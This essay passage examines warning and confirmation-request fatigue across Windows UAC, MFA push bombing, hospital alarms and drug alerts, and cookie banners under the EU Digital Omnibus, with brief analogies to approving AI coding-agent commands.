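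- the same prompts without the dimmed screen
- no prompts

The default relied on automatic elevation, which gave certain Windows programs administrator rights without a prompt. Russinovich explained that a program had to be in a folder that standard users cannot modify and carry the digital signature that Microsoft uses only for code included in Windows, which excluded other Microsoft software. An ordinary program also had to request automatic elevation in its description file or be on a short built-in list. Task Manager met these conditions. Microsoft left out the command prompt because it can run any script, so a developer could have used it to get administrator rights for almost anything.

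Many users wanted to add programs to the list because some software they used every day triggered a prompt each time it started, but Microsoft refused. Russinovich argued that an installer, which already has administrator rights while it runs, could add its own program to the list, and the program's makers would then never need to fix it. The refusal kept pressure on software makers, but users still got prompts for programs they had good reason to trust.

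Before choosing the default, Microsoft compared it with the Vista setting. Jon DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes two groups of ordinary users with a pre-release version of Windows 7, one on each setting. People began to find the prompts irritating when they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions with the Vista setting and 4% with the new one. Malware infection rates, which Microsoft measured by how often its Defender software removed something, did not differ meaningfully between the groups.

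This is one of the few comparisons of confirmation requests that measured harm as well as clicks. It suggests that the extra prompts gave little or no protection, which is unsurprising because most of them were about people's own changes to Windows settings. But DeVaan did not give the size of the groups. If infections were rare and the groups small, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and Defender could count only the malware it recognized. The limit of two prompts a session marks when people became annoyed, and they may have stopped reading the prompts earlier or later.

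Microsoft expected the finished system to show 29% fewer prompts than Vista, Computerworld reported before the release.

### The objections and Microsoft's reply

Critics found a weakness in the beta's new default, which allowed changes to the UAC setting without a prompt because it was itself a Windows setting. In January 2009 the blogger Long Zheng showed that a program already running on the computer could use this to turn UAC off silently. DeVaan replied that this was not a vulnerability, because the malicious program would first need the user's consent to get onto the machine. Dozens of readers answered that they wanted only one more prompt, for changes to UAC itself.

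Microsoft gave in within days. Its *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced that any change to the setting would need confirmation, and compared this to entering the old password before choosing a new one. The critics were right that the extra prompt would demand almost no attention, since most people change the setting once or never, and it protected all the other prompts.

The second objection, which was harder to answer, was that a malicious program can try to act through one of the programs that Windows trusts to elevate themselves. Russinovich agreed that this was possible, but argued that the two settings were equally secure against malware, because under the Vista setting it could also get administrator rights by exploiting an elevation that the user had approved. He and DeVaan both insisted that UAC was not a security boundary, meaning a barrier that Microsoft commits to keeping impenetrable.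 Microsoft had wanted UAC to be one early in Vista's development, but gave up because too many existing programs would have stopped working.

Russinovich's reply is consistent, but in it he concedes major weaknesses in the prompt. If a program had no digital signature, the prompt showed only its file name, so malware could replace the file without changing what the user saw. The prompt also didn't list the other code that the program would load. A user could therefore read the whole prompt and still approve something harmful, as with a coding tool's prompt to run "python3 setup.py".

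UAC still reduced risk in other ways. Much of the malware of the time was written to run with administrator rights and failed without them, and the improvements in ordinary software let more people work in standard accounts. DeVaan considered standard accounts the most effective protection against malware. Both benefits come from running programs with fewer rights and don't depend on users judging prompts well.

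### Administrator Protection in Windows 11

Microsoft has since built a stricter replacement for UAC, called Administrator Protection. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, Windows creates an administrator token through a hidden, separate account after each approval and destroys the token when the program closes. Malware in the user's own account therefore has much less access to programs running with administrator rights. The user must also confirm each request through Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, for example with a PIN or fingerprint.

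Administrator protection removes automatic elevation, so users may see more prompts, according to *Enhance application security with administrator protection in Windows 11*. This reverses the main change Windows 7 made to reduce prompts. Microsoft evidently now thinks that trusted programs are too useful to attackers. People may not read the additional prompts, since entering a PIN can become as automatic as clicking a button.

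Microsoft released Administrator Protection in an October 2025 update, withdrew it, and began releasing it again in late summer 2026. It is off by default. Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* explains that companies can turn it on for their employees' computers. Microsoft called it a new security boundary in earlier documentation, but Brink reports that the company no longer classifies it as one. A user who commented on Brink's tutorial found that AMD and Logitech services requested administrator rights at every sign-in, so some software makers still have the same work to do as in 2007.

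### Push notifications and the Uber breach

Many companies require a second step after the password when an employee signs in. In its simplest form, the employee's phone shows a notification with buttons to approve or refuse the sign-in. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these confirmation requests repeatedly by trying to sign in again and again. Security specialists call this push bombing or MFA fatigue. MFA stands for multi-factor authentication, the general term for sign-ins with more than one step.

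An attacker got into Uber's internal systems in September 2022 through repeated sign-in requests. By Uber's account, the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password and kept trying to sign in with it. The contractor did not approve the requests at first but eventually accepted one. The person who claimed responsibility also said they had posed as a member of Uber's IT staff, so persuasion may have mattered as much as fatigue.

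Push bombing differs from the browser and Windows cases because many dangerous requests arrive in a short time, so rarity can't explain why an employee approves the thirtieth one in an hour. The employee may well know that something is wrong and approve just to stop the notifications, or may tap the wrong button.

Even a very high catch rate gives weak protection against repeated attempts, because the attacker needs only one approval. If a person refuses each false request with probability c, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one approval in n requests is 1 − cⁿ. At a catch rate of 99%, the chance is 39% after fifty requests. Real requests are not independent, since some people grow suspicious after the first few and others wear down.

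Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. Microsoft's Alex Weinert wrote in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with a hundred users' stolen passwords has a 63% chance of getting into at least one account by sending each person one notification.

### Number matching

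Number matching makes it much harder to approve a sign-in request blindly. The sign-in screen shows a number, usually two digits, which the employee must type into the phone to approve the request. If someone else is trying to sign in, the employee cannot see that screen, and a guess at a two-digit number has about a one in a hundred chance of being right. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for Authenticator push notifications from May 2023.

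Most of the evidence that number matching works comes from its design. A single tap on "approve" no longer lets anyone in, so the simple form of the attack fails almost by definition. The number of break-ins it has prevented is much harder to estimate, because Microsoft introduced it for all users of the app, which left no similar group without it for comparison, and because attackers who can no longer rely on fatigue can turn to other methods. In *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended it only as an interim measure for organizations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

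The agency's reservation is well founded, because a correct number proves only that the person approving can see the sign-in screen or is in touch with someone who can. An employee can enter the right number after seeing it on a fake website that relays the real sign-in page, or after hearing it from a caller who claims to be from the IT department. In both cases, the employee has paid attention to the number but is wrong about who is signing in.

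A coding tool that made the user copy a code before deleting a database would have the same weakness. It would stop reflexive approvals, but it wouldn't show that the user knew which database they were deleting. Having the user type the database's name would be a better test, because the answer depends on what they are approving, though people can also copy a name without thinking.

With security keys and passkeys, the phishing-resistant methods the agency preferred, users don't have to make this judgement themselves. The device or browser checks the website's address and will not complete a sign-in for an imitation, even one that would fool the employee. Automated review of agent actions applies a similar idea to commands, although the consequences of a script are far harder for a machine to check than a web address.

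## Hospital alarms and medication alerts

Hospital staff get two kinds of frequent warning. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood pressure moves outside set limits, and a nurse decides whether to respond. Prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug or dose that may be unsafe, and the doctor must change the order or override the alert. Only the medication alerts are confirmation requests, because the order can't proceed until the doctor responds. But monitors record the patient's condition, so researchers can check afterwards which alarms were correct, which they could not do for certificate warnings with Chrome's logs.

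### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy, Pablo Garcia, 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra. The correct dose was one tablet, UCSF physician Robert Wachter said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). The error is central to *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter's book about computers in medicine.

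In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber traces the overdose to a correction. A pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her order so that the dose came to 160 milligrams. She typed 160, meaning the total, but the order screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the unit from her first entry. The system therefore recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram. Each tablet contained 160 milligrams, so the order came to about 38½ tablets, one for each kilogram the boy weighed.

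The software warned the resident that the dose was much too high, and she overrode the warning. The medical education site ALiEM suggests she did so because most of the alerts she had seen were unnecessary. The order then got past a technician and a pharmacist, and a robot processed it.

A nurse, Brooke Levitt, was the last person who could have stopped it. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her, but she decided not to ask the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system confirmed a dose of 39 tablets. Levitt wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. Salber adds that she was working on an unfamiliar ward and that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing,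 but he survived.

Alert fatigue plausibly explains the resident's override, but not what Levitt did. She noticed the problem and looked to the barcode scan to check it, but the scan only compared the tablets with the order, and the order was wrong. Wachter told The World that people defer to the technology because they are used to it being right more often than they are.

The hospital had several checks, but they weren't independent. Suppose that each of four reviewers misses one dangerous order in ten. If they judge independently, all four miss only one in 10,000. If the last three simply accept the first reviewer's judgment, all four miss one in ten. Likewise, a person who approves an agent's command because an earlier check let it through adds little protection.

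### How many bedside alarms are false

In March 2013, the year of the overdose, Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in UCSF's five adult intensive care units. They counted 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

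Four nurses with research training then examined 12,671 audible heart-rhythm alarms. They compared each alarm with seven tracings of the heart's electrical activity and, when necessary, with blood pressure readings and the patient's records. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false.

| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Heart has stopped | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32.3% |
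| Ventricular tachycardia (dangerously fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Slow ventricular rhythm | 1,260 | 96.7% |

One patient produced 45% of these alarms because some of that patient's tracings were too faint for the monitor to detect each heartbeat. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on one person, but even if all of that person's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

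Drew and colleagues called an alarm false only if the monitor had misread the patient, and many of the correct alarms were for events that needed no treatment. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted thirty seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. The treatment guideline does not call for drugs in shorter episodes. Staff had to recognize 12 emergencies among 3,861 alarms of the same type, or about one in 320. The low-prevalence effect would be strong at that rate in a laboratory.

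### Slow responses and deaths

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to time nurses' responses to 5,070 alarms on a children's ward and in a children's intensive care unit. About seven in eight alarms in intensive care, and 99 in 100 on the ward, needed no action, although most were technically correct. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when more alarms that needed no action had sounded in the preceding two hours.

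The study is good evidence that needless alarms and slow responses are correlated, but weaker evidence that the alarms dull nurses' attention. A busy shift could produce both, and a nurse who has just answered ten needless alarms has some reason to expect another and may choose to respond less quickly. The study measured response times, so it doesn't show whether slow responses harmed any children.

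Reports of individual deaths link alarm fatigue to harm more directly. Drew and colleagues describe a patient at a prestigious hospital who had a cardiac arrest after several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death, which became public in 2010.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years to June 2012, including 80 deaths, according to UCSF School of Nursing. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily and probably report deaths more readily than near misses, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common the incidents are or how often they are fatal. In more than 60% of the cases, the alarm had been wrongly turned off or could not be heard everywhere it needed to be. Fatigue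 doesn't explain why staff couldn't hear an alarm, but it is a more likely reason for turning one off, as with User Account Control in Windows Vista. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors, found studies in which staff deliberately disabled alarms because earlier experience had exhausted them. Of the 48 studies of alerts it covered, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones.

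### How often doctors override medication alerts

In research on prescribing, a doctor who "accepts" an alert follows its advice and usually changes the order. Overriding an alert is therefore the equivalent of approving a confirmation request. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues reported override rates of 49% to 96%.

More recent figures are in the same range. Between 2019 and 2021, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of them. The doctors had usually been right, or at least the pharmacists had nothing to add. Even so, if the other overrides were similar, about 1,100 of the roughly 34,000 would have led to a recommendation.

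Many alerts are also correct about the drugs but useless to the doctor. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem, or the problem did not matter for that patient.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* has enough detail for a rough estimate of the catch rate. It covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts, a high share compared with other studies. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and a sharp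 fall in blood pressure.

If that sample was typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 19% of all alerts. Even if they were right to accept every alert they accepted, they heeded only 40 of every 59 that mattered, or about two-thirds. The true figure could be lower, because people sometimes accept an alert they could safely have ignored. It could also be higher, because the sample came from the prescribers with the most overrides. Still, heeding about two-thirds of the alerts that mattered is far from blind approval, even though prescribers overrode 60% of all alerts.

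### Workload, repetition and the number of reminders

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two possible explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. The first is cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The second is desensitization, which is close to habituation and predicts that an alert works best when it is new.

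The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats about the same patient.

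Suppose the 30% fall applies at every level, and a clinician who sees one reminder per visit accepts 30% of reminders (an invented rate).

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 21% | 42 |
| 3 | 14.7% | 44 |
| 4 | 10.3% | 41 |

Under these assumptions, the third reminder adds almost nothing to the total number the clinician acts on, and the fourth reduces it. The median clinician in the study saw 3.2 reminders per visit. But the study compared different clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders, so clinicians who saw many reminders may have had more complicated patients. The researchers adjusted for the number of conditions patients had, but this is only a rough measure of how hard a visit is.

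The number of patients or visits per year made no difference to acceptance. That counts against the idea that busy clinicians override more, but annual totals can't show whether someone pays less attention at the end of a long day. Ancker and colleagues also tested for desensitization by following six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder that became less useful as patients got the vaccine elsewhere. This test was also weak, because the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year and a new one may have seemed familiar from the first day. They also cite a trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

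Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so the researchers could hardly measure a decline in acceptance. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept an alert, but still accepted only 0.9%.

About a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who had overridden the first alert overrode 99.9% of the repeats. Chrome remembers a user's decision about a certificate warning for a limited time, and doing the same for drug alerts would remove most of these repeats with little downside. The system would have to discard the decision when the patient's condition or other drugs changed, because the interaction might no longer be safe.

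### When an overridden alert leads to harm

Some studies and investigations have examined whether patients were harmed after alerts were overridden, which a high override rate alone does not show. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, summarizes a study of antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. Many of the overdoses in these prescriptions reached patients and caused symptoms. Because the researchers looked only at overridden alerts, they could not show how much of the harm fatigue had caused.

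PSQH's *Cutting Overridden Medication Safety Alerts at DeKalb Medical* describes a fatal overdose. A doctor repeated another doctor's mistake and ordered 100 milligrams of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. The hospital's system alerted the pharmacist to the unsafe dose, but the pharmacist missed the error. The pharmacy director told inspectors that pharmacists may override alerts by mistake because they face so many false alarms. The director's account of the cause is informed, but the director's department was under investigation.

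Another case on PSNet resembles the UCSF overdose. A hospital's software set phenytoin, a drug for seizures, to three doses a day by default. A resident overrode the alert about the resulting overdose, and the patient had temporary symptoms of poisoning. Afterwards the hospital changed the default to one dose a day. This prevents the error, whereas a more prominent alert would still have relied on doctors to catch it each time.

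### Removing alarms that nobody needs

Hospitals can silence many monitor alarms by adjusting the settings to the patient. One patient in Drew's study had a persistent irregular heartbeat at 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour over six days, and 15,433 of the alarms were for a high heart rate. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular rhythm alarm to a silent message.

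A short delay can also help when a brief change is harmless. In a UCSF heart unit, monitors sounded 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart tracing that can indicate poor blood supply. The change has to last at least a minute to meet the diagnostic criterion, but 91% of the alarms ended sooner, so a one-minute delay would have removed them. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted thirty seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Such a delay would be dangerous for an alarm about a stopped heart, so hospitals have to set delays separately for each type of alarm.

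Training seems to help less. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. Even with the manual, they silenced, delayed or ignored more than half.

Prescribing software also has irrelevant alerts that hospitals can remove. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired some of them. The rate could have fallen even if the pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully than before. For example, if pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. Removing the alerts saved the pharmacists time either way, but to show that their attention improved, the hospital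 would have had to compare how they handled the same alerts before and after the change.

Timing also affects whether people read an alert. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Some staff felt no fatigue, because the alerts were so poor that they had stopped relying on them.

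### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Researchers have begun to use machine learning to decide which alerts a doctor should see. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes models that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppress some accordingly. The review reports that this is feasible in single-hospital studies, which is a much weaker result than a trial showing that patients are safer.

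Training data is a serious problem for these filters. A model trained on the responses of Ancker's clinicians, who overrode more than 99% of drug alerts, could reach 99% accuracy by predicting an override every time. It would suppress every alert, including those the clinicians were wrong to override. Pharmacists' judgements about which overrides were appropriate would be better training data, but they are expensive to collect. A hospital could also keep showing a random sample of the alerts the filter would suppress, and have pharmacists check whether any were important.

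### Ranking alerts by severity

Ranking alerts by severity is meant to limit interruptions to the most serious dangers. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals, only one of which ranked its drug interaction alerts. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 34% at the other.

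That is a very large difference, but two hospitals can differ in many other ways. A rate of exactly 100% may also mean that clinicians were not free to refuse. If software blocks an order, every doctor will "accept" the alert, whether or not they read it.

Severity levels alone don't keep doctors from overriding serious alerts. A 2009 study in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* examined about 230,000 drug-safety alerts and found that doctors overrode 89.6% of the high-severity alerts and 92.9% of the low-severity ones. High-severity alerts made up 63% of the total, so doctors had little reason to treat them as exceptional.

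### Harm from hard stops

A hard stop prevents a doctor from completing an order. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) summarizes a randomized trial, published in 2010, in which Strom and colleagues tested a hard stop that was almost impossible to get past. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that UCSF gave Pablo Garcia. Taking the two together can increase the risk of serious bleeding. The trial included nearly 2,000 prescribers, according to The People's Pharmacy, and those who met the hard stop had to check with a pharmacist before continuing.

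The hard stop changed what doctors prescribed, but it also delayed treatment, so the trial ended early. Some patients went without important medication for up to three days. Some people need both drugs despite the risk, and a doctor who has to stop to call a pharmacist may get distracted and leave the order unfinished.

The delays show that refusing an order can itself cause harm. Someone who turns back from a suspicious website usually loses a few minutes, but a patient with an infection can become much sicker without an antibiotic. Hard stops therefore need to be right much more often than ordinary alerts, and someone must be able to authorize exceptions quickly. The trial tested only one pair of drugs, so it doesn't rule out hard stops for combinations that no patient should ever take, where nobody has to weigh the danger against the need for treatment.

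## Cookie banners and click-through terms

The company behind a cookie banner usually wants people to agree, whereas browser makers and hospitals want people to take their warnings seriously. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and some let advertisers track that person across sites. EU law requires websites to ask before they store most cookies. Software companies similarly need customers to click "I agree" on licence agreements, whether or not they have read the terms.

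Users may also have to accept the terms to use the software at all, and MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* points out that "accept" and "don't accept" are not real choices in that case. The harm from accepting carelessly is less immediate than the harm from ignoring a phishing warning, which may lose someone money that day. People who accept tracking rarely learn what happened to their data. This also makes a catch rate hard to calculate, because researchers can't easily sort consents into harmless and dangerous ones the way the nurses in San Francisco sorted heart alarms.

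People may accept every banner out of habit, or because the designer made refusal harder. Experimenters can partly separate these causes by randomly assigning visitors to different versions of the same banner. Differences in acceptance rates between versions come from the design. People who accept even the most neutral version do so for other reasons, such as habit, indifference, real agreement, or a belief that refusing will block access.

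### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in one of twelve versions, which varied three features. Users accepted more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. They accepted less often when the request was polite or the button labels presented the decision as voluntary.

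The effect of politeness contradicted earlier findings in social psychology. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that a polite request makes people slightly more willing to agree, but that automatic responses outweighed this effect. Users had apparently learned from years of licence agreements that such dialogs must be accepted, and they blindly accepted new ones that looked familiar. The researchers looked at how long people took and whether they opened the online help to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

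This is habituation spreading between similar messages, as in the Batman experiment with browser notices. But some of the effect may have come from people who read the buttons. A label styled like a licence agreement suggests that the program won't work if they refuse, while a label that stresses choice indicates that they can safely refuse, so a careful reader could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. The licence-style versions got more consent without hiding or obstructing anything, though a company that knew of the result could use the same wording to manipulate people.

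### How many people read the terms

Some economists have argued that it doesn't matter if most customers ignore the terms. If a few read them and avoid companies with unfair ones, competition should force those companies to improve their terms for everyone. Bakos and colleagues call this the "informed minority" hypothesis in a 2009 working paper.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to test whether enough shoppers read licence agreements to push companies to offer better terms. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it, so they are unlikely to have that effect. Shoppers could easily compare companies online, so the researchers concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding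 the terms.

This result can be explained without habituation or manipulation. The study measured whether people opened a document, and Herley's reasoning about time and harm readily justifies leaving it unopened. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 software sellers and found that making the agreement more prominent made people only about 0.36 percent more likely to view it. Even if that figure is in percentage points, it amounts to fewer than four extra viewers per 1,000 shoppers.

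In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) planted absurd clauses in the terms of a fictitious social network, NameDrop. One clause allowed it to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and another required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the 543 participants, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses. They spent an average of 51 seconds on a text that would take at least 15 minutes to read.

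The catch rate for the planted clauses was therefore about 2%. A "quick join" option on the sign-up page let participants skip the separate privacy policy, and 74% used it. They could not skip the terms, so that option doesn't explain why they spent only 51 seconds on them. The terms were far longer than any permission prompt, so the result is better evidence about unread documents than about short requests that people have seen too often.

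### How a banner's design changes the answer

Consent notices became much more common in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different notice designs on 82,890 visitors to a German online shop over four months, showing each visitor one version.

The first of their three experiments, with 14,135 visitors, varied the notice's position. People were more likely to interact with a notice in the lower part of the screen, especially on the left. In the second, with more than 36,000 visitors, the researchers varied the number of choices, highlighted some buttons and ticked some boxes in advance. More people accepted tracking when they could only say yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company individually. Highlighting and pre-ticked boxes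 also had a large effect. The third experiment changed the notice's wording.

Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively agree to third-party cookies if notices complied with the GDPR's principle of data protection by default, which rules out boxes ticked in advance. The rest don't necessarily object to tracking, because ticking boxes takes effort and some participants in a follow-up survey said they clicked notices away out of habit. A visitor with that habit accepts tracking if the boxes start out ticked and refuses it if they start out empty.

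Graßl and colleagues' *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* reports two smaller experiments that support this view. The first tested "dark patterns", designs that push people towards the answer the company wants. Most of the 228 participants agreed to every request whether or not the design pushed them. The second experiment used the same techniques to favour privacy, making the private option the default or obstructing the other one, and more people chose privacy. The dark patterns probably had little effect because acceptance was already so common that it could hardly rise.

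*Cookie Disclaimers* (Berens, Dietmann and colleagues, 2022) found that the look and label of the reject option changed people's decisions, but that for some users the design mattered less than their own attitude. A ban on manipulative designs would therefore change many people's choices, but it would not get anyone to read the banner.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The consent rule comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which at first required only that websites tell people about cookies and let them refuse. A 2009 update required websites to get permission first, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a new Article 88a would move the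 rules on cookies and personal data into the GDPR, and Article 88b would cover consent and refusal through automatic signals.

Visitors would be able to refuse with one click, so websites could not hide the reject option behind extra menus. After a refusal, a website would have to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. People could also set their preferences once in the browser, which would pass them on to every site. Large browser makers would have had four years to add this feature.

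The EU's member states agreed their own position in the Council on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the main differences.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One click | One click |
| Wait after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Preferences set in the browser | Websites must respect them | Removed |
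| Location of the cookie rules | GDPR | ePrivacy Directive |

The Council also wants to let websites skip the banner for more purposes. A site could count its own visitors without consent, for example, if the statistics were anonymous and it didn't share the data or combine it with data from elsewhere. It also wouldn't need consent for security functions or for measuring the results of advertising based only on the page being viewed. Tracking people across several sites would still need consent.

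None of this is law as of December 2026. The Council and the European Parliament have to agree on a text, and they can't start negotiating until Parliament has a position, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of Parliament discussed a first draft report in July, according to Tar (2026) in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The Council's text would then give member states 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law, so even a deal in 2027 might not change many banners before 2029.

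### The waiting period as a limit on requests

A waiting period is a legal limit on how often a website may ask the same person the same question. Without one, a website can keep asking until the person agrees, much as an attacker can send repeated sign-in requests to a stolen account. Suppose someone visits a site every day and refuses tracking 95% of the time. If each decision is treated as independent, the site's chance of getting at least one yes can be calculated with the same formula as for sign-in requests.

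| Wait after a refusal | Most requests in a year | Chance of at least one yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | Nearly 100% |
| Three months | 4 | 19% |
| Four months | 3 | 14% |
| Six months | 2 | 10% |

The choice between four and six months therefore matters much less than having a limit at all. Someone with a firm objection may refuse every time, but the calculation shows how a site can get consent from people who are occasionally careless by asking often, without any manipulative design. Rudl reports that Germany argued in the Council for a three-month limit and for exceptions that would let websites ask again sooner. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position.

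The limit applies to each website separately, so it does little to reduce the total number of banners. Someone who refuses tracking on 60 regularly visited sites could still get 180 banners a year with a four-month wait. Someone who visits 1,000 sites once each could get 1,000 banners, however long the wait. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme, 2011), like Herley's work, treats attention as a resource that everyone who makes requests draws on. A per-site limit caps only each website's share of it. Of the Commission's main ideas, only the browser setting would have replaced these separate decisions with one.

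Websites may also find ways around the limit. The rule forbids asking again for "the same purpose", but it is unclear how courts would interpret this for services with several overlapping functions, according to *Digital Regulation*, an analysis of the Commission's text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company could perhaps describe its advertising slightly differently and ask again after a week. A site also has to recognize returning visitors to know that they have refused, so people who delete their cookies for privacy may see the most banners.

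### Objections from privacy groups and industry

Privacy groups disliked much of the Digital Omnibus but mostly wanted to keep the browser setting. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that in September 2026, nineteen associations behind the "Kill the cookie banner" campaign urged lawmakers to adopt the Commission's proposal on cookies. The Austrian group noyb said dropping the setting would leave Europeans making billions of clicks a year. It accuses website operators of using annoyance and dark patterns until users give the answer the operators want.

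EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wanted stronger privacy signals, but it also wanted the cookie rules to stay in the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the device whether or not the information on it is personal. The Council kept the rules there but dropped the signals. EDRi also wanted tighter technical limits on any access without consent. Exemptions reduce the number of banners by removing the user's decision, which helps only if the exempted uses are harmless.

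In a joint statement, Lewiatan and other Polish business chambers supported the aim of reducing cookie fatigue but called browser-level consent technically outdated and legally inconsistent (Lewiatan, 2026). The legal complaint has a reasonable basis, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed. Someone who ticked a box in a browser two years ago has not considered what a particular website does with data, though neither has someone who accepts a banner in two seconds.

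Money is the larger issue for publishers and other websites that depend on advertising, because tracking makes their advertisements more valuable. Many more people would probably refuse tracking if they could do so by leaving one browser setting alone. The Commission had tried to protect the press by exempting media services from the duty to respect browser signals, according to Khoshbakht (2026), but this would have left banners on the news sites that many people visit every day.

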